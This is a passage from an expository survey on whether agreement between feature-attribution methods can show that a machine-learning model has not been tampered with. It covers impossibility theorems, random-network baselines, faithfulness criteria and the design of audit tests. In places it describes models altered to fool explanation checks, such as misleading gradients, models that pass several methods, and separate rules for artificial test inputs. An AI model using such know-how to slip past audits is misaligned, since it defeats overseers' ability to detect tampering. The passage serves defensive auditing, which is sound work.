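How much a second clean check should reassure anyone depends on whether the two methods miss the same tampered models. Suppose that 10% of models are tampered with, that each check misses 20% of those, and that honest models always pass. After one clean check, the chance of tampering is about 2.2%. A second clean check lowers it to about 0.4% if the misses are independent, but leaves it at 2.2% if both checks miss the same models.

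Sometimes the overlap follows from the mathematics. Sarpong and Commey list several methods that compute the same quantity under certain conditions. One version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients when the steps in the input are small, and one version of LRP matches gradient × input on ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants added inside each unit). Under these conditions, agreement between the two methods adds little evidence beyond what either gives alone.

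Methods with different formulas can still share a blind spot, as gradients and occlusion did on the tax model, where both depended on inputs that never occur. The reliable way to measure this overlap is to run both checks on deliberately altered models and count how many pass both. That count could still be too low, because a manipulator who knows both checks can look for a model that passes both, as the alteration that lowered a feature's rank under six methods suggests.

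### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that agreement can be worthless even when nobody has tampered with anything. They ask whether an attribution can answer a question about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether slightly raising a feature would raise the output. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

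- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.
- The possible models are varied enough that one can behave in a given way near the input and be adjusted freely elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
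- The baseline distribution gives some weight to inputs outside that neighborhood.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Now take any test that sees only the attribution and answers yes or no. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a "yes" among all models that have the behavior, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a "no" among all models that don't. The theorem states that

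$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A weighted coin that comes up "yes" 70% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

Two models with a single feature show why:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = \min(3x,\; 2 - x)$$

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness, so they return 1 for both models, and occlusion does too. But raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g, so the attributions don't show which way the output will move, even though all three methods agree.

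Using more complete and linear methods doesn't help, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a model can receive the same score from all of them, however the model behaves near the input. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Here it returns 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change.

The theorem covers only complete and linear methods, and only the worst case. It also doesn't imply that methods disagree, as the two models above show. Later work often makes the result sound broader. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods must therefore disagree.

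In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a machine-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. Collinear features carry the same information, like income and tax at a fixed rate. Their order in a ranking is close to random, so an examiner shouldn't read much into two methods agreeing or disagreeing about it. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

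Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. One extra query at x = 1.1 is enough to distinguish the two functions above, since f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9.

### Comparing with random networks

Methods can also agree about something that has little to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

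The paper collects similar results from interpretability research. Attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible findings on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes running the same method on many randomized copies of the network. If T_obs is the result on the trained network and T_b the result on the b-th of B random copies, the p-value is

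$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If four of 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one, the p-value would be 5/101, or just under 0.05. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test to probes on BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of movie reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained network, but their results on every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes did better on the trained network than on the random copies only in the middle layers, and by a smaller margin than the usual comparison with guessing suggests.

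The comparison shows that a probe's success may depend little on the network's training, not that the other layers lack the information. Even a random network receives different numbers for different words, and words such as "awful" are a good clue to sentiment.

The same test would work for agreement, with T as the rank correlation between two methods. Two heatmap methods might agree because both highlight the sharp edges in a photograph, and they would then agree about as well on a random network. This could happen with guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly depend on the learned weights. An examiner who finds a correlation of 0.6 on the trained network and around 0.6 on its random copies can conclude almost nothing about what the network learned.

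To detect tampering, an examiner needs to compare the model with untampered models trained for the same job, not random networks. An altered model has learned a lot, so its explanations can easily differ from those of a random network and still be misleading.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a problem that neither comparison solves. Several incompatible explanations may fit all the available measurements equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. Two methods may then agree only because they resolve the ambiguity in the same arbitrary way. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, then narrowing the set by asking more varied questions, such as what effects targeted interventions have.

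### Training a model so that methods agree

Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained models both to be accurate and to make two attribution methods agree. On three datasets, agreement rose on new data, even between methods not used in training. The developer has to trade some of this agreement against accuracy.

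Their aim was to make explanations less confusing, not to hide anything. But higher agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. A variant of the first toy function illustrates how they might:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,x_1x_2$$

At the input (1, 1), occlusion gives x₁ a score of 1 + c and SHAP gives it 1 + c/2. If training shrinks c from 1 to 0.1, the gap between the methods falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The function is then almost a weighted sum, so a single list of scores describes it more faithfully than before. However, the model is also simpler and may be less accurate.

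Two methods can also agree closely because they share an error, as the gradient and exact integrated gradients did on the rapid wave that depends on the difference between two features. Training that rewarded agreement between these two methods would have nothing to correct in that model.

When a model has been trained to make two methods agree, better agreement between other methods is a good sign, because a simpler model explains it better than an error shared by only those two methods. A stronger test would delete the highest-scoring features before and after the training and check whether the scores predict the change in output more accurately afterward. An examiner should also ask whether the provider trained for agreement, because if it did, unusually high agreement may be no reason for either suspicion or reassurance.

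### Whether criteria of faithfulness measure the same thing

Such a deletion test needs a criterion of faithfulness, and the criteria also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many of them measure different quantities, rather than measuring the same quantity more or less well.

Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations using infidelity and two criteria that use only the top two features. Sufficiency measures the drop in output when only those two are kept, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when only those two are removed, so a large drop is good.

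| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first, although none of the numbers contains a measurement error. Because the features interact, the explanation that best predicts the effects of removing single features isn't the best guide to which pair is enough for the model to work or which pair it needs.

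Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in one general form:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ scores the model's response to each one, and 𝒜 combines the scores, usually by averaging. The criteria differ in their choices of ν, ℓ and 𝒜. According to Shanklin and colleagues, requiring explanations to be accurate doesn't settle these choices, because an explanation doesn't specify what it claims. For example, a list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the way people will use an explanation should determine the criterion.

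Their main case is the notice in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

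Researchers disagree on when the question of faithfulness arises. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) treat methods defined by a closed formula, such as gradients, as faithful by design. Under that convention, the misleading gradients of the altered BERT classifiers would count as faithful because they are the correct slopes, even though a deletion test would reject them.

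Shanklin and colleagues accept agreement as a check when several procedures estimate the same fixed quantity. But if two criteria define different quantities, their agreement doesn't validate either one, and their disagreement doesn't show that either is faulty.

The opposing view is that convergence between independent methods is strong evidence, an idea with a long history in psychological measurement. Suppose two methods each have a 50% chance of naming the most important of 20 features, and otherwise pick one of the other 19 at random. They will both be right 25% of the time and agree on the same wrong feature only about 1.3% of the time. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

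$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25/19} = 95\%$$

Two mediocre methods have produced a reliable answer. But if they always make the same mistakes, agreement leaves the chance at 50%.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the examiner asks a coarse question, such as whether a loan model responds to the entry for sex at all. Occlusion, SHAP and activation patching measure different quantities, so there is no reason to expect equal scores, but all three can help answer that question. If they all find a clear effect and their likely errors are unrelated, that is good evidence that the model responds to the entry. Shanklin and colleagues are right that such agreement wouldn't validate the exact scores. It also wouldn't settle which reason a notice should list first.

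### Requirements of a usable test

A test for tampering has to begin with matched settings, as in Sarpong and Commey's four steps. Bove and colleagues note that even methods with the same mathematical goal can differ because of how programmers implemented them, so the examiner should also record the software. The methods still need different weaknesses, or their agreement will be weak evidence.

The examiner then needs **honest reference models** with the same design and similar training data. To work out how many, the examiner can use the p-value formula for random networks, with T as the disagreement between two methods and honest models in place of random ones. With 19 references, the lowest false-alarm rate the test can be set to is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. If 1% of models are tampered with and the test catches 80% of them, a flagged model has about a 14% chance of having been tampered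 with at the 5% false-alarm rate, and about a 45% chance at the 1% rate. Training 99 references is practical for small credit models but not for large language models.

The provider shouldn't know which methods the examiner will use. Rieger and Hansen suggest keeping the heatmap method secret or choosing it at random, and their results on altered images support this. The protection is weaker against a provider who controls the model and can target several likely methods at once. Secrecy also lets a careless or biased examiner keep trying methods until one gives a suspicious result. The examiner could avoid this by giving a third party a sealed list of methods and thresholds before receiving the model, and publishing the list afterwards.

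Finally, the examiner should change the suspect feature directly and see whether the decisions change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this remedy, which doesn't depend on how any attribution method divides credit. The altered records must be realistic, so related entries such as "husband" must change too. Otherwise, a model with a separate rule for artificial inputs could pass the test.

If none of 200 such changes alters a decision, the examiner can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of similar records would be affected. Agreement between attribution methods can't provide such a precise bound on one feature's effect. The bound doesn't rule out the use of a substitute feature, so the examiner still has to compare the decisions by group.

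The examiner has to choose which feature to check directly, and with hundreds of features may not be able to test them all. It is reasonable to start with features on which the methods conflict and sensitive features that rank high under only one method. A sensitive feature deserves a direct check even if every method ranks it low.
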